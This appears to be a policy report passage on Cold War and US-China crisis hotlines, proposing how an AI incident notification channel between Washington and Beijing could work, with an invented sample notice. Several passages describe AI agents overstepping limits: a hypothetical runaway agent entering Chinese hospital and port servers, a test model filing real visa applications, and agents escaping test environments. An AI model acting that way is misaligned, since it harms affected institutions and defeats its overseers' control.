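Once a duty officer has the facts and permission to share them, someone has to word the warning so that a tired stranger in another capital will understand it the first time, and then get it to the people who need it. Washington and Moscow have worked on this longer than any other pair of rivals, and an AI channel could copy much of what they built.

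### The hotline

In October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, their leaders wrote to each other through embassies. On the 26th Nikita Khrushchev sent President John Kennedy a long letter that hinted at a way to end the crisis. According to the American embassy in Moscow's *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought the letter to the embassy at 4.43 p.m. Translating it, sending it to Washington and delivering it took more than eleven hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The telegram is marked 7 p.m., so the translation apparently took a little over two hours and most of the delay came afterwards.

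The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables by Western Union. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that staff could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, Radio Moscow broadcast the decision because that was faster than any private route.

The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each capital got teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent by wire. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. They needed the backup because a Danish bulldozer and a Finnish farmer's plough both cut the cable. Each government promised to keep its own end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Each sent its messages in code and supplied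 the other, through the embassies, with the key tapes to decode them.

The negotiators deliberately chose text over voice. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that telephone calls would have depended on rapid interpretation, while written messages gave leaders time to read carefully before responding. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated the message. A 1963 press caption reproduced by the Crypto Museum described the use of both languages as a protection against translation errors. If the sender translates and picks the wrong word, the receiver has no original to check it against.

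Leaders first used the hotline in earnest on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled having to get the line extended to the White House. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin where the planes were going and why, so that the Soviet Union would not think the United States was joining the war. His message is probably the hotline's closest precedent for an AI notification. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action.

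The Moscow Times (2013) reported that presidents had used the text line more than 15 times by 1990 and have since preferred to telephone. The line's equipment changed to fax and then, in 2008, to email, according to IEEE-USA InSight. For AI incidents, text has an extra advantage that was not needed in 1963. A duty officer can paste forty network addresses into a message without a mistake, but could not easily read them aloud through an interpreter.

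### The agreement on accidents

Unlike the hotline memorandum, the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, required its parties to send messages. Ruhl proposed it as a model for an agreement on AI incidents, and its main articles adapt fairly well. The last column gives one possible AI version of each.

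| Article | What the two governments agreed in 1971 | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | To notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war. The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless. | Notify immediately when an AI system acts without orders in the other country's networks, and get it shut down |
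| 3 | To notify each other immediately if missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, and this could risk war | Report an unexplained intrusion that seems to come from the other country before responding to it |
| 4 | To give notice of missile launches beyond national territory towards the other country | Give notice of planned tests that the other country might detect and misread |
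| 5 | To act, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, so as to reduce the risk of being misread. Either side may give or request information. | Allow either side to ask a question without making an accusation |
| 6 | To use mainly the hotline for urgent messages | Name one line for urgent messages |

Article 3 is the most useful for AI because it puts a duty on the government that sees something strange. In the Medicare case, a duty only on the country the model came from would have achieved nothing, since neither OpenAI nor the American government knew what the model had done. A Chinese ministry that found the intruder first could have sent the network addresses to Washington and asked whose they were.

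Article 2 is harder to adapt because an AI model can misbehave for weeks before its developer or government finds out. The duty would have to begin when the government learns of the incident, not when it happens.

### The duty offices

In the early 1980s a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed joint centres where the United States and the Soviet Union could discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents. In 1987 the negotiators settled for something narrower, a pair of offices to exchange the notices that treaties required. The American office is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping the centres to nuclear matters.

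The centres seem to have lasted partly because their job was narrow. The governments could exchange messages without first settling arguments about doctrine, and they could add new subjects one agreement at a time. By 2023 the American centre was serving 13 treaties and agreements and exchanging messages with more than 50 international partners besides Russia.

The messages follow fixed formats. A notice of a missile launch, for example, gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the notices "in essence preauthorized" because the governments have agreed on the contents in advance, so the officer on duty does not need a minister's approval to send one.

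Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, described a State Department centre where a few officers are always on duty. They and their Russian counterparts test the line every two hours, with a person at each end. In its first year the centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. From 2017 to 2022 it exchanged 12,892 with Russia under just one treaty, New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

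These figures show that the line works, but not that it has prevented a war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who clearly admire the centres, say so too, and add that the effect on risk depends on who reads the messages and how they react.

The centres also have some experience with computer networks. In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links for communicating about cyber threats. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical signs of malicious software. The nuclear centres would carry formal notices and questions about serious cyber incidents. The White House cyber coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council would have a secure telephone line for use in a crisis.

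This is the closest existing model for an AI channel, and it sensibly lets engineers talk to engineers while duty officers handle the formal messages. But the governments have hardly used it. The American centre recorded only 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022, including exchanges with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The best-known use of the Russian link was a warning in October 2016 about interference in the American election. That was a complaint about a deliberate act, so it is a poor test of how the link would handle an accident.

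### What still works in 2026

Russia stopped sending New START notices in 2023, when it suspended its participation in the treaty over the war in Ukraine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). The United States kept sending its own until that June, hoping Russia would resume. Officials told Hammer that Russian notifications would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. The treaty expired in February 2026.

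The US-Russian line for nuclear warnings is still in place despite the collapse in relations. Russian officials still say they are committed to giving notice of ballistic missile launches and to communicating in a nuclear crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A bill before Congress would write the American centre that operates the line into law. The two governments have kept at least the means of warning each other while on opposite sides of a major war, which is encouraging for a US-China channel. But they had exchanged routine messages for 35 years before relations collapsed, and the AI channel would start without that history.

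China has some practice with fixed-format notices, mostly with Russia. The two countries notify each other of missile launches, and agreements from the 1990s provide for yearly exchanges of data on forces near the border. Gottemoeller and Zhukov still expect Beijing to find routine messages uncomfortable, because Chinese officials are not used to sending messages without their superiors' oversight.

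### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's northern coast. On Russian radar it looked like a missile, possibly from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who spent several minutes discussing with military leaders whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable terminals for ordering a nuclear strike. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to doing anything irreversible.

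The Norwegians had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch in advance, by the usual procedure, but the information never reached the Ministry of Defence or the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that nobody knows why. They think it fair to assume that a notice sent to the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. It would at least have started in the Ministry of Defence, but the centre is an office that handles treaty notices, and there is no way of knowing whether the notice would have got from there to a radar station in the north.

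The scientists in Norway had done everything expected of them and must have thought the notice had been delivered. An AI notification could easily fail in the same way. If Washington sends it to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, the people who need it, as the radar crew did, are the engineers at the port, the analysts tracing the intrusion, and any officers preparing a response. A diplomat could log the message correctly and leave it until morning while all of them still believed they were under attack.

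The two governments need to agree on who in the receiving government gets each kind of message, and how soon. The 1963 US-Soviet hotline memorandum committed each government to deliver messages promptly, but only to its head of government. In an AI incident, engineers need the message first because they can check whether it is accurate and use it to stop the damage.

### What to put in the message

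The nuclear centre's best-known message was two sentences long. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised its forces' alert level, which Russia was bound to notice. The usual military link was down because one of the hijacked planes had hit the Pentagon, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent the message through the centre. The first sentence gave the new alert level, and the second read: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

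That message covered what the Russians would see and what it meant. An AI notification has to do the same, but with less certainty and more technical detail. It should contain:

- The time when the event began, and the time when the sender learned of it. Without the second, a receiver who finds older traces will assume that the sender kept quiet.
- The type of system, and who runs it. "A software agent operated by a private company" is enough for a first message, and the model's name can follow if it helps.
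- The effects seen so far, and whose records they come from.
- What the sender does not know.
- Whether anyone has stopped the system. "Stopped on the company's own machines" and "stopped everywhere" are very different claims.
- Technical signs by which defenders can recognise the system, such as network addresses, file names and hashes (short codes calculated from a file, which identify exact copies of it).
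- A person to contact, and the time of the next update.

The technical signs matter most because they are the only part of the message that a Chinese analyst can check against the port's own records instead of taking the sender's word. A match would show that the sender was describing the right event and was willing to help stop it, but it would not prove that the American government was uninvolved.

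Companies can supply most of these facts if someone asks for them. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident in one paragraph. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, a notice of that length would have answered most of the ministry's questions.

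Hoefer also reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and has assigned Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, to work out how. This would be a good time to settle what the reporting form should include. If companies already give Washington the items listed above, a duty officer can forward most of their report without rewriting it. California's form would be inadequate because it has no question about which systems a model got into, or where.

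Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on existing templates, including the OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. These could supply agreed names for types of system and harm. But the templates serve people who study incidents afterwards, and an engineer trying to find an intruder needs addresses and hashes more than categories.

### What to leave out

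Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution, intelligence exchange and arguments about AI governance out of the channel. The ban on attribution should cover only accusations, so that a sender can still write "our government did not order this".

The sender should also leave out anything that would help someone repeat the incident, including the instructions that made the model misbehave, ways around its safeguards and, at first, the software flaw it used. Intelligence agencies will want to remove any hint of how they learned of an event, so the message should use the company's records where possible. It does not need the names of patients or customers.

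Reassurance is risky when the sender can't yet be sure it is true. In October 1986, after an explosion aboard a Soviet missile submarine off Bermuda, Moscow told Washington that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or radioactive contamination. Two days later the submarine sank with its missiles and reactors. No nuclear explosion followed, but no one could have been sure of that when Moscow sent the message. OpenAI made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it told Australia that it had no evidence of access to credentials and then had to correct itself. A statement such as "the company has not yet checked this" is less reassuring, but the sender won't have to withdraw it.

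The message should not include demands. The sender can ask the receiver to preserve its records, which helps both sides. But a request to hold off on retaliation is a negotiation, so somebody senior should make it on another line.

A suspicious reader will wonder what a message this bare leaves out. A fixed form helps, because if every first message omits the same things, the reader can't infer anything from the omissions. A hacker who saw the message could also misuse the technical signs in it, copying the agent's file names and the addresses its traffic seemed to come from to hide a real attack among the accidental ones. Defenders would have to treat a match as a strong clue and keep looking for activity that did not fit.

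### An invented example

The following made-up message uses the case of the runaway agent that broke into a hospital group and a port. Its network addresses come from a range reserved for examples.

> INVENTED SAMPLE
>
> Emergency notification 7, first message. Sent 12:40 UTC, 14 January (20:40 in Beijing).
>
> 1. Event: an AI agent operated by a private company in California is acting outside the company's instructions.
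> 2. Times: the agent left the company's test system at about 10:30 UTC. The company noticed at 11:50 and told this office at 12:15.
> 3. Effects, from the company's records: the agent has entered at least 23 servers in China. One appears to belong to a hospital group and another to a port.
> 4. Status: the agent has not been stopped. The company has shut down all copies on its own machines, but copies are probably still running on servers in China.
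> 5. Signs: connections from 203.0.113.16 to 203.0.113.31, and a program named "jobrunner2" that uses most of a server's processing power. Hashes are attached.
> 6. Not known: how many other servers the agent has entered, whether it has copied patient records, and how it reacts when a server goes offline.
> 7. Government involvement: a separate message will follow.
> 8. Please pass this to your national computer emergency team and to the operators in line 3, and keep all records.
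> 9. Please acknowledge by 12:55 UTC and state who has received this message.
> 10. Next update: by 13:40 UTC, even if there is no news. Contact: the duty officer, quoting notification 7.

Officials would want to soften line 4 more than any other, but doing so would harm the hospital. Line 7 looks evasive on its own, but if it appears in every first message, the Chinese officer will know that it reflects procedure and that the State Department is still waiting for answers from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

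Line 6 contains a warning because the hospital's engineers might otherwise shut down a server without first copying its data.

### Signatures, languages and receipts

The receiver has to know that the message is genuine. A criminal might forge a notification telling a bank's defenders that a robbery in progress was a harmless accident, to gain time to finish it. A telephone call is no longer much protection, since fraudsters have already used AI-generated video to impersonate company managers. A digital signature is better. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. As in 1963, embassy staff could carry the keys by hand, so that nobody could substitute false ones over the internet. A valid signature proves who sent the message, but the message could still be false.

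Translation will be harder than it was with Russian, at least at first. The American centre's watch officers work in six languages, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, and Chinese is not one of them. Hammer reported that the centre was testing machine translation in case it could no longer find enough linguists to cover every language around the clock.

Some of the most important words are easy to misread in translation. Chinese uses the same word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". An American notice of a "safety incident", meaning an accident, could therefore read the same in Chinese as notice of a "security incident", which suggests an intruder. The two governments could avoid most of this confusion by agreeing beforehand on the form's wording in both languages. If an officer ticked "unexpected behaviour, no human instruction" in English,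 the Chinese version would show the agreed phrase, and only the free text would need translating. The sender should still include the original so that a linguist can check the translation.

The channel needs two acknowledgements. The first, sent within minutes, would confirm that a person had read the message. An automatic receipt is not enough, because OpenAI's email to Australia arrived but then sat in a mailbox until the following afternoon. The second would name the bodies that had received the message. The Norwegians never got such a confirmation from the Russian Foreign Ministry. If neither acknowledgement came, the sender would telephone the embassy.

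### Routine use and emergencies

In 1962 American negotiators wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies, but Elmgren and Koh want officials to use the AI channel regularly. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a way to combine the two approaches in a future network of nuclear centres. Routine notices would use ordinary formats, while a special crisis notification, rarely sent, would prompt urgent calls inside the receiving government.

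Elmgren and Koh do not define their three tiers in their preview, but they say they draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum distinguishes between information sharing, which is continuous and informal, incident reporting, which is triggered by a particular event, and incident response, which means containing the damage.

The channel might use three tiers along the same lines. The lowest would carry test messages and technical news, such as a newly discovered way for agents to escape from test environments. The middle tier would carry notices and questions about incidents that are over or doing little harm, with answers due in a day or two. The Medicare break-in would have belonged there by the time OpenAI discovered it. The top tier would carry messages like the sample and set off an alarm in both duty offices. Officers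 could move an incident up a tier without permission but would need the other side's agreement to move it down.

Tests take very little effort. The hotline's first message, on 30 August 1963, was the test sentence "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", which uses every letter and digit on an English keyboard. Testing the AI line every two hours, as the nuclear centres test theirs, would show that it worked and that someone was monitoring it at each end.

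The test message would not reveal a problem like the one in 1995, because it stops at the duty office. The governments need drills to find such problems. Twice a year, say, an American company could report an imaginary runaway agent, with harmless files planted beforehand on a server at a Chinese port. The drill would end when an engineer at the port used the signs described in the message to find the files. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how fast the nuclear centres translate messages and pass them between agencies, and the same measurements here would show where a notification was held up. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue that would review real incidents, and it could review the drills too.

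### If the networks are part of the problem

An AI incident may damage the systems that officials need to report it. An agent loose in government networks could block a message or read the other side's plans for stopping the agent. Officials might also lose the channel if they cut international connections to keep the agent out.

The older lines offer some protection against this. The American nuclear centre has two back-up sites and reaches Russia by both satellite and undersea cable. When the two countries added satellites to the hotline in 1971, the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union required them to keep the original circuits running until the new ones worked and both sides agreed to drop the old ones. An AI channel should likewise have two routes that share no equipment. Its terminals should stay off the ministries' ordinary networks and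 run no AI software that an intruder could manipulate. Duty officers would have to carry files between those networks and the terminals by hand, which is slow but probably takes less than ten minutes.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has a more ambitious design called CATALINK, a communications system that would keep working in a conflict. A leader or duty officer would type a short message into a simple dedicated device. A mesh network, in which every station can pass messages on to others, would then carry it over whatever radio, satellite or cable links survived. The hardware and software would be open to inspection, so that no government would have to trust a rival's equipment. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by the institute's Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy, discusses the new US-China line and argues that the two capitals need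 a habit of talking.

The openness would suit Washington and Beijing, which have each spent years removing the other's technology from sensitive networks. The rest of CATALINK may be more than an AI channel needs. The institute designed it for nuclear crises, and no government is publicly known to use it. Most AI incidents would leave satellites and telephones working, so waiting for a new global network would delay the channel to cover its rarest cases. Each country already has an embassy in the other's capital with its own communications. As a cheaper last resort, an embassy officer who knew the contents of a notification could carry a printed copy across town.

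## How earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing have worked

The United States and China already have several ways to warn each other of danger. In one crisis after another, American officials called Beijing and could not get anyone senior to talk to them, and faulty equipment was rarely the reason. The designers of the AI incident channel need to know why those calls failed and whether a warning about a runaway AI agent would fail for the same reasons.

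### The existing links

In April 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure telephone line between the two presidents. President Bill Clinton said the line would make it easier to confer "at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022). Other links followed, often after a scare. Most of the dates below come from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) and *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023).

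| Link | Since | Who uses it | Purpose | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | 1998 | The two presidents | Any urgent matter | Secure telephone call |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | 1998 | Naval and air officers | Safety at sea and in the air | Working groups and a yearly session |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008, with video from 2015 | Defence ministers and senior officers | Crises and routine contact | Written request, then an encrypted call |
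| Memorandum on major military activities | 2014 | The defence ministries | Notice of activities the other side might misread | Voluntary notices |
| Memorandum on rules of behaviour | 2014 | Ships' captains and pilots | Safe encounters | Agreed conduct, reviewed every year |
| Space contact | 2015 | Officials who track satellites | Avoiding collisions in orbit | Direct warnings |
| Cybercrime contact | Agreed 2015, set up 2016 | Police and security ministries | Requests for help that get stuck | Call between senior officials |

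The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) and the 2014 memoranda are not hotlines. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014) builds on the MMCA and on international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Those rules cover how ships should pass each other safely, but not whom a captain should contact after a collision.

The formal terms of the cybercrime contact come closest to what an AI incident would need. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that if malicious cyber activity came from one country's territory, its government would respond promptly to the other's requests for help. An American AI agent in a Chinese hospital's servers would look like such activity. But the contact serves criminal investigations, which usually take months, and the ministerial dialogue it belonged to appears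 to have last met in 2017. There is no public case of anyone using the contact in an emergency.

### The rules for a defence call

The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex agreed by the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice for ordinary calls but lets either side ask for a call without notice in a crisis. The other side should then reply in writing within 24 hours, and the two should preferably talk within 48 hours of the request. If the person requested is unavailable, either side can propose somebody else. This is a little better than the general requirement of 48 hours' notice that accounts of the link often describe, which Elmgren and Koh give as one reason why the link would be too slow for AI incidents.

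A day is still too long for the defenders in the hypothetical case, who have one night to decide what is happening to the hospital and the port. The annex also makes the arrangement voluntary and allows a negative reply, so a minister who refuses a call in writing has followed the procedure.

The annex requires the written request for a call to state the reason, which is useful for AI incidents, though perhaps not by design. An American official could put the warning in the request, saying that a private company's AI agent had got into Chinese servers without orders. Staff in Beijing would then have read the warning even if their minister never took the call. No published account describes anyone trying this.

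David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for greetings on Chinese holidays. When the subject was sensitive, he said, they would offer to check and call back once their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen" (*U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, Fortune, 2023). Regular tests would not have revealed this reluctance.

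### Belgrade and Hainan

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. This is the closest case in the record to what an AI notification would have to do, because one government was trying to tell the other that it had caused deaths without meaning to.

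Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin on the leaders' line, which was then barely a year old, according to Elmgren and Koh. Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang refused to take the call for several days and suspended military contacts. Clinton apologised in public on 10 May, while crowds were besieging the American embassy in Beijing, and the two presidents spoke on 14 May. Jiang's colleagues may have needed a day or two to agree on a position, but that can't explain a week's delay.

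On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where the authorities held its 24 crew members. Accounts of the silence that followed disagree:

- Freeman and McFarland say that the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher.
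- Pacific Forum says that China answered no calls for 24 hours, and that the leaders' line was not used.
- Michael Green, a former White House official, said that President George W. Bush made 12 attempts to reach Jiang and failed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

The first two accounts may both be right if the ambassador got through before anyone else did. An unused line is harder to reconcile with 12 failed attempts, unless Bush's staff tried to arrange a call by other routes. The difference matters for designing a new channel, because getting one side to call and getting the other to answer are separate problems. Negotiations in Beijing ended the dispute after 11 days, when Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. The crew flew home the next day.

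The Defense Telephone Link did no better at first. In March 2009, a year after the two ministries agreed to set it up, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalled that when the Americans called, "it just rang". Fortune reports that it took about 24 hours for officials from the two armed forces to talk.

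In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone that was collecting data in the South China Sea. The ship's crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone back but then ignored them, and the Americans apparently did not use the defence link. China returned the drone after five days. Neither side treated the episode as an emergency, which fits the wargame evidence that people respond more mildly when they lose a drone. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence of how the link would perform if a drone were heading for a Chinese destroyer.

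### Refused calls and cancelled meetings

Accounts of these crises tend to group cancelled meetings with refused hotline calls. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank, wrote that Chinese officials suspended "crisis communication channels" after the Belgrade bombing, the Hainan collision and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996. But the two governments had no hotline in 1996, so the contacts they could call off were ordinary military visits and talks. Cancelling those delays preparation for future accidents, but it doesn't leave a current accident unexplained in the way that refusing a call does.

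In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Freeman and McFarland report that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to reach their Chinese counterparts that month and could not. On 5 August, two days after Pelosi left, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled a planned call between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings. It did not cancel the telephone link, but Elmgren and Koh argue that the other cancellations made the link effectively unusable. Austin next met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia in late November, about a week after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in Bali.

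China refused a call over the defence link during the balloon incident of 2023. A large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States at the start of February. American diplomats asked Beijing about it and got no answer at first, then only slow ones, which Chen attributes to Chinese officials' assumption that the balloon was not a big issue. This time Washington called off a meeting, Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. On 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down. Within hours Austin asked for a call, and Wei declined. China's Defence Ministry later said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for one.

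Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. The two countries' defence ministers did not speak substantively until April 2024, more than 14 months after the shootdown, partly because Wei's successor as defence minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions and Beijing would not agree to a formal meeting while they remained in place. Still, diplomatic contact resumed far sooner than military contact, which supports the case for having civilians run the AI channel.

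Austin called after the shootdown, too late to prevent it. A useful explanation would have had to come from Beijing several days earlier, when the balloon first appeared and Chinese officials could have said what it was carrying and whether they could steer it. In that sense, China owed the notification. The balloon is therefore one of the few cases that bear on whether China would send a warning about something of its own that had strayed, though commentators mostly remember it for the American call that Beijing refused.

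### The calls that got through

In 1998 Clinton used the new leaders' line to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, according to Chen. Pakistan went ahead with the tests, but the line worked as intended. China was not a party to the dispute, and Jiang had nothing to lose by taking the call.

The calls of 2020 and 2021 are more important. In October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, US officials learned that Chinese commanders seriously feared a surprise attack. Milley called General Li Zuocheng, reportedly on the defence link, and Ruhl quotes his reported assurance: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." In January 2021, after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Milley called Li again and spoke with him for more than an hour, telling him that the American government was stable and would not attack.

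Chinese officers took these calls because they wanted information that only the Americans had. Nobody had been killed, so Beijing was not waiting for an apology, and talking to Milley did not look like giving in. Freeman and McFarland also partly credit unofficial meetings between scholars and retired officers, through which the Pentagon learned how worried the Chinese were. Without those meetings, Milley might not have known that he needed to deny anything.

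An AI incident would share features with both sets of cases. The Chinese defenders would badly want the facts, as Li did in 2020. But American software would already have harmed a Chinese hospital, and the public might be as angry as it was in 1999.

These few successes probably understate how often the links have worked. Governments keep most crisis communications secret, as Ruhl notes, and frustrated officials are more likely to talk about an unanswered call than a routine conversation that settled something. Almost all the published accounts are American, and in almost all of them the Americans placed the call, so hardly anything is known about how quickly Washington would answer a call from Beijing.

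Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met at Woodside in November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke by video that December, defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, and MMCA talks resumed in April. In September 2024 the American commander in the Pacific held a first call with the Chinese general responsible for the South China Sea. Two months later Defence Minister Dong Jun declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China was still refusing meetings to show displeasure, although this time the other contacts continued.

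### Explanations for the silence

Americans who have worked on these links often blame Chinese silences on the clearance that officials need from above. Freeman and McFarland argue that clearance can take days, and that a junior official who spoke to the Americans before getting it could be accused of being under foreign influence. This explains silences of 12 or 24 hours, like those in 2001 and 2009, quite well, but it does not explain why Wei turned Austin down. His ministry gave a reason for that, so somebody must have made the decision.

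China's displeasure explains the longer silences better. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate in 2023 that China opened and closed channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States, and the ministry's remark about the wrong "atmosphere" comes close to confirming this. The way the longer silences ended also supports this explanation. Jiang took Clinton's call after a public apology, and military talks resumed in 2023 after the presidents had met, with no telephone repairs or changes in procedure in either case.

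Chinese officials and scholars raise a more basic objection, which Freeman and McFarland sum up as "seatbelts for speeders". They argue that by making a collision less likely to end in war, a hotline makes it safer for American aircraft to keep patrolling close to China's coast. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu said the best way to prevent accidents was instead for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

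Hu Bo of Peking University adds that the Cold War comparison is misleading, because the Soviet Union roughly matched the United States in military strength and China does not. As the weaker side, China cannot be as open in building such mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others. A country that relies partly on its rival's uncertainty has less reason to reduce it. Chinese military writing also treats crises as something to exploit. Chen cites the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook that advises turning unavoidable crises to political advantage.

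Some Chinese authors disagree. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, has praised the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, so he evidently thinks rules between rivals can work. An unnamed Chinese military expert said in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that effective communication and emergency response mechanisms could stop unexpected incidents from escalating. A state-owned newspaper would be unlikely to print that if Beijing rejected crisis communication in principle.

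The argument about speeders fits Hainan and the surveillance ship of 2009, when American forces were operating near China. But the embassy in Belgrade was thousands of miles from China's coast, and the balloon was a Chinese craft over the United States. Answering the calls in those two crises would not have made American operations near China any safer. Chinese leaders may sincerely believe the argument and still refuse a particular call mainly because they are angry.

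The objection could also apply to an accident at an American AI company, even though Washington would not have sent the agent. If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems every few weeks, and each break-in was followed by a notice that it was unintentional, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the channel was allowing American companies to take risks with Chinese networks, and that the remedy was to make the AI safer rather than to apologize faster. A notice that also reported what the company had changed since the last incident would partly address this concern.

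Slow decisions are the easiest of these problems to design around. Ruhl has suggested a text line on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without formally replying, and Freeman and McFarland think this would suit China's hierarchy. It is harder to design around a government's refusal to answer because it is displeased. A president can punish the other side by refusing to hear an apology, but a government gains little by ignoring a list of network addresses that would help it save a hospital. Beijing might well use the list that night and say nothing to Washington for a week. Washington would then have to avoid treating the silence as a sign that China was preparing to retaliate.

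### The maritime talks as a model

Godek and Elmgren model their proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue on the MMCA. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks, incidents and domestic rules, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue from precedent that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps a narrow scope and has practical or strategic value for both.

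In November 2025, delegations under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) met in Hawaii and went through typical encounters at sea and in the air, according to Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). They met again in Honolulu in May 2026, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command sent officers from its fleet, its air forces and the Coast Guard (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026). They next met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the delegations reviewed how the rules of behaviour had worked over the year and exchanged ideas on topics for 2027.

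The participants fly the planes and sail the ships, and they review events that both sides recorded. An AI dialogue could do the same with a case like the Medicare break-in. Engineers from the company would explain what the model did, the defenders would explain what they saw, and the officials would learn where the two accounts differed. This seems to me the best idea in the proposal. It would also give each government some experience of how the other describes failures before it had to judge such a description in a hurry.

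The MMCA talks have had serious interruptions, however. In 2020 the Chinese delegation did not appear after a disagreement over the agenda. In 2022 Beijing cancelled the talks over Pelosi's visit, and the delegations did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024. The agreement had also been in place for three years when the Hainan collision happened, but it neither prevented the collision nor helped to settle the dispute in the first days.

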